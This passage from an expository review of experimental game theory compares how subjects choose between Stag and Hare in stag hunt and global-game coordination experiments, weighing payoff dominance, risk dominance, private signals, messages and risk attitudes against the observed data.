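Subjects can also depart from both criteria when the two agree. *Why Do Experimental Subjects Choose an Equilibrium which Is Neither Payoff Nor Risk Dominant?* describes a two-by-two game in which one equilibrium was both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant, but only half the subjects chose the corresponding strategy. This is a problem for Harsanyi and Selten's theory, which selects that equilibrium and so predicts that every subject would choose that strategy. The paper proposes a modified form of risk dominance as an explanation.

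Silva (2024), in *Coordination in stag hunt games*, looks for influences on play that the critical probability doesn't capture. Two games had the same critical probability for Stag (0.54), the same optimisation premium and the same relative variation in payoffs, but the second had a larger gap between the payoffs of its two equilibria. Between the first round and the seventy-fifth, the share of subjects choosing Stag fell from 64% to 50% in the first game and rose from 81% to 88% in the second.

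Silva's own measure compares how attractive Stag is for its payoff with how attractive Hare is for its safety. For g(x), first divide all payoffs by 4, so that Stag together is worth 1. Hare together is then worth x/4 and a lone hare hunter gets (x+1)/4. The measure favours Stag when

1 − x/4 > x/4 − (1 − (x+1)/4),

which means when x is below 7/3. So it favours Stag in g(2), where risk dominance selects Hare, and Hare in g(2.9), where payoff dominance selects Stag. Silva tested it on ten experiments with 33 different games and found that it predicted choices better than risk dominance, the optimisation premium or relative riskiness. Groups still needed a stronger advantage to settle on Stag than to settle on Hare, so a game just below the threshold may well end in Hare. The measure also has no derivation from what rational players should believe. It describes how people trade payoff against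 risk.

### Private signals about shared payoffs

In a global game, small private errors in players' information about payoffs should make them choose the risk-dominant action. Cabrales, Nagel and Armenter (2007), in *Equilibrium selection through incomplete information in coordination games*, tested this in a two-player game with two actions, Stag and Hare. Stag paid 80 if both players chose it and 0 otherwise. Hare paid X whatever the partner did, where X was 50, 60, 70, 80 or 90 with equal probability. Each player saw one of five signals, which narrowed X down to two or three neighbouring values.

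Four steps of elimination leave Hare as the only choice. Players with the two highest signals expect X to be above 80, so they choose Hare. Players with the middle signal then choose Hare, followed by those with the second-lowest signal. A player with the lowest signal expects X to be 54, and so needs a 67.5% chance that the partner will choose Stag to choose it too. Only partners with the same signal might still choose Stag, and the chance of meeting one is 43%, so this player also chooses Hare.

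Subjects played 50 rounds with random partners from a group of eight. Across all rounds, 5% chose Stag after the highest signal and 33% after the lowest. Choosing Hare after every signal became the most common behaviour, but the subjects' comments suggest that they learned it by reacting to results, not by working through the elimination. They quickly stopped making dominated choices, but were slower to drop choices that were bad only because others had stopped making dominated ones. When Cabrales and colleagues told other groups the value of X, 62% chose Stag at X = 50, and some groups settled on the better equilibrium.

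A second version tested whether learning explained the result. It kept the critical probabilities of the first but cut the optimisation premium from 80 to 32. Eliminating dominated strategies again leaves only Hare, but 73% chose Stag after the lowest signal, and some groups had not converged on Hare after 50 rounds. The size of the loss from a mistake affects people who learn from their earnings, but it does not affect which strategies are eliminated.

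Heinemann and colleagues ran an experiment modelled on currency attacks, with larger groups and a continuous range of payoffs. Fifteen subjects at a time chose between a safe payoff, 20 or 50, and a risky action that paid Y if enough of them chose it and nothing otherwise. Y ranged from 10 to 90, and the number needed fell as Y rose. In the harder version, the risky action succeeded at Y = 44 if at least nine of the fifteen chose it. In 13 sessions everybody saw Y, and in 12 each subject saw a private signal within 10 points of it. The 345 students made ten such choices in each of sixteen rounds, eight rounds with each safe payoff.

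About 92% of the inexperienced subjects' strategies were consistent with taking the risk only above a cutoff. The table compares the average cutoffs in the harder version with the predicted cutoffs. A lower cutoff means that subjects took the risk more often.

| Safe payoff | Payoff dominance | Risk dominance | Global-game limit | Observed, Y known | Observed, private signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
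| 20 | 20 | 44 | 44 | 37.8 | 42.0 |
| 50 | 50 | 67.4 | 64 | 52.6 | 57.0 |

With the error size used in the experiment, the global-game equilibrium is 41.8 for the lower safe payoff, which almost exactly matches the behaviour of subjects with private signals. For the higher safe payoff it is 66.0, and these subjects took the risk far more often than this equilibrium implies. *The Theory of Global Games on Test* (2004) concludes that behaviour with known payoffs departs from the global-game solution towards payoff dominance, and that private signals bring behaviour closer to that solution.

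When Heinemann and colleagues made success easier, the average cutoff fell from 37.8 to 26.3 with a safe payoff of 20 and Y known. Risk dominance and the global-game solution both predict a fall, while payoff dominance predicts no change. Heinemann and colleagues also found no sign that knowing Y made behaviour erratic, although the game then has many equilibria. Most groups that knew Y quickly found a clear dividing line and kept to it.

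Heinemann and colleagues could account for many of the observed cutoffs by assuming that each subject expects every other subject to take the risk with probability 2/3. The cutoffs predicted by this assumption were within 2 points of the observed ones in 64% of cases, compared with 18% for risk dominance. The researchers chose 2/3 after seeing the data, so it needs to be tested on new data.

*Sentiments, strategic uncertainty, and information structures in coordination games*, by Szkup and Trevino, reports an experiment in which two players decided whether to invest at a cost of 18. For values of θ between 0 and 100, an investor received θ if the other player also invested and nothing otherwise. The payoff-dominant cutoff is 18 and the risk-dominant cutoff is 36. The 202 subjects played 50 rounds in fixed pairs. Each saw θ with a normally distributed error, whose size differed between treatments.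 In some sessions, subjects also reported their beliefs about θ and about their partner's choice.

| Standard deviation of error | Equilibrium cutoff | Observed | Observed, beliefs reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | several equilibria | 22.1 | – |
| 1 | 35.3 | 27.6 | 19.2 |
| 10 | 28.3 | 40.2 | 28.8 |
| 20 | 18.7 | 35.8 | 40.7 |

Subjects with the most precise signals had the lowest cutoffs, near the payoff-dominant value, although in theory the cutoff should rise towards 36 as the errors shrink. The theory depends on a player at the cutoff thinking the partner equally likely to invest or not. But someone indifferent at a signal of 27.6 must expect the partner to invest with probability of about 18/27.6, or 0.65, which is close to the 2/3 that fitted the currency experiment. Consistent with this, subjects' reported beliefs about their partners were more optimistic than in equilibrium when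 signals were precise and more pessimistic when they were noisy, while their estimates of θ were fairly accurate.

Fixed pairs could have built up trust over 50 rounds, so Szkup and Trevino ran a check with precise signals and a new partner every round. They found similarly low cutoffs. These results count against using the global-game limit to predict the exact cutoffs of two people with good information. The theory's prediction that people use cutoffs was much more accurate.

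### Messages when payoffs are private

McDaniel's experiment comes closest to the running example, since one of its games is g(2) with private information on one side. The informed player knew whether the game was a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma, in which Hare is dominant although both players would do better if both chose Stag. The uninformed player got a hint that was right 70% of the time. In some sessions, the informed player could first send a message stating their intended action. The 150 subjects each kept the same partner for sixteen rounds and swapped roles every four.

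In g(2), messages did not significantly increase the share of pairs in which both players chose Stag. McDaniel also ran a version in which a lone hare hunter got 1 instead of 3. In that version, when the hint pointed to the stag hunt, messages raised the share from 35% to 85%. Even when the hint pointed to the prisoner's dilemma, messages raised it from 6% to 68%.

Aumann's argument about promises predicts a difference of this kind in the stag hunt itself, because a player who intends to hunt hare has no reason to mislead the other when hunting hare alone pays only 1. Informed players sent the Stag message 75% of the time and chose Stag 66% of the time in g(2), compared with 91% and 96% in the other version. But lowering that payoff from 3 to 1 also cuts the critical probability for Stag from 2/3 to 2/5, which makes Stag risk-dominant, and McDaniel concedes that the design cannot separate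 the two explanations. An earlier experiment by Kenneth Clark, Stephen Kay and Martin Sefton (2001) gives some reason to doubt Aumann's explanation, because many subjects still used messages to agree on the worse equilibrium after the incentive to mislead was removed.

Khan (2017), in *Essays in the Experimental Analysis of Conflict*, tested Baliga and Sjöström's arms race model, in which both players have private costs. Khan simplified the model to a few types and varied whether the multiplier condition held and whether players could send messages. Messages reduced arming even when the only equilibrium without them was for everybody to arm. Baliga and Sjöström predicted this effect, but the result does not confirm their mechanism, in which the toughest and mildest types send the same message. People who dislike breaking promises would also arm less after talking.

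Khan also tested a later model of theirs in which an outsider can provoke conflict by publicly recommending the aggressive action. More players chose that action in some treatments with recommendations, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Khan suggests that players may have ignored the outsider, which is also an equilibrium.

### Money, partners and private types

All these critical probabilities assume that subjects care only about average earnings. Suppose the payoffs of g(2) are amounts of money and a hunter values each amount at its square root. Stag is then worth 2p on average and Hare 1.73p + 1.41(1 − p), so the critical probability rises from 0.67 to 0.84. If this hunter chose Hare at p = 0.75, an experimenter using 0.67 would wrongly call the choice a mistake.

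Some experiments try to remove the effect of risk attitudes by paying in lottery tickets. Each point is a 1% chance of winning a fixed prize, so a subject who maximises expected utility should maximise average points. Dal Bó and colleagues ran their sixteen games this way with another seventy subjects. Choices differed significantly from those in the money version in three games in the first round and in none by the last. Risk attitudes may therefore matter little, or the lottery may fail to remove their effect. Cabrales and colleagues did not use the method because Selten and others had cast doubt on it. They suspect that some of their subjects enjoyed risk.

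Theories of selection concern a single meeting, but most experiments let subjects play many rounds, and later choices reflect what happened earlier in the session. First-round choices avoid this problem, but subjects may not yet understand the game when they make them. Changing partners does not make the rounds independent. A group of eight that plays 75 rounds produces one history, so the 64 subjects in each of Battalio's games provide eight observations of where a group ends up.

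Expecting to meet the same partner again also affects how people play. In another experiment by Clark and Sefton (2001), which McDaniel cites, subjects reached the better equilibrium in the first round 60% of the time when they knew they would keep the same partner, and 30% of the time when they knew they would not. Similarly, in the data pooled by Dal Bó and colleagues, among games with a critical probability of 0.8, Stag was more common in experiments where the same two people could expect to meet more often.

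Subjects can also have different private types in a game whose payoffs the experimenter has announced. Marginal Revolution's *Is it harder for high-caste men to coordinate?* (2014) quotes an experiment by Benjamin Brooks, Karla Hoff and Priyanka Pandey, in which high-caste and low-caste men in India repeatedly played the same stag hunt. High-caste men were significantly less likely to reach the better equilibrium. After hunting stag alone, they were 29 percentage points less likely than low-caste men to keep trying for that equilibrium. Brooks, Hoff and Pandey suggest that only the high-caste men took the loser's payoff as an insult.

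If the insult lowered a hunter's payoff by 1 in g(2), the expected payoff from Stag would be 4p − (1 − p), and the critical probability would rise from 2/3 to 3/4. A partner who suspected this would have less reason to hunt stag, even if the insult did not bother them. The two would then be playing a Bayesian game with a distribution of types that the experimenter neither chose nor measured.
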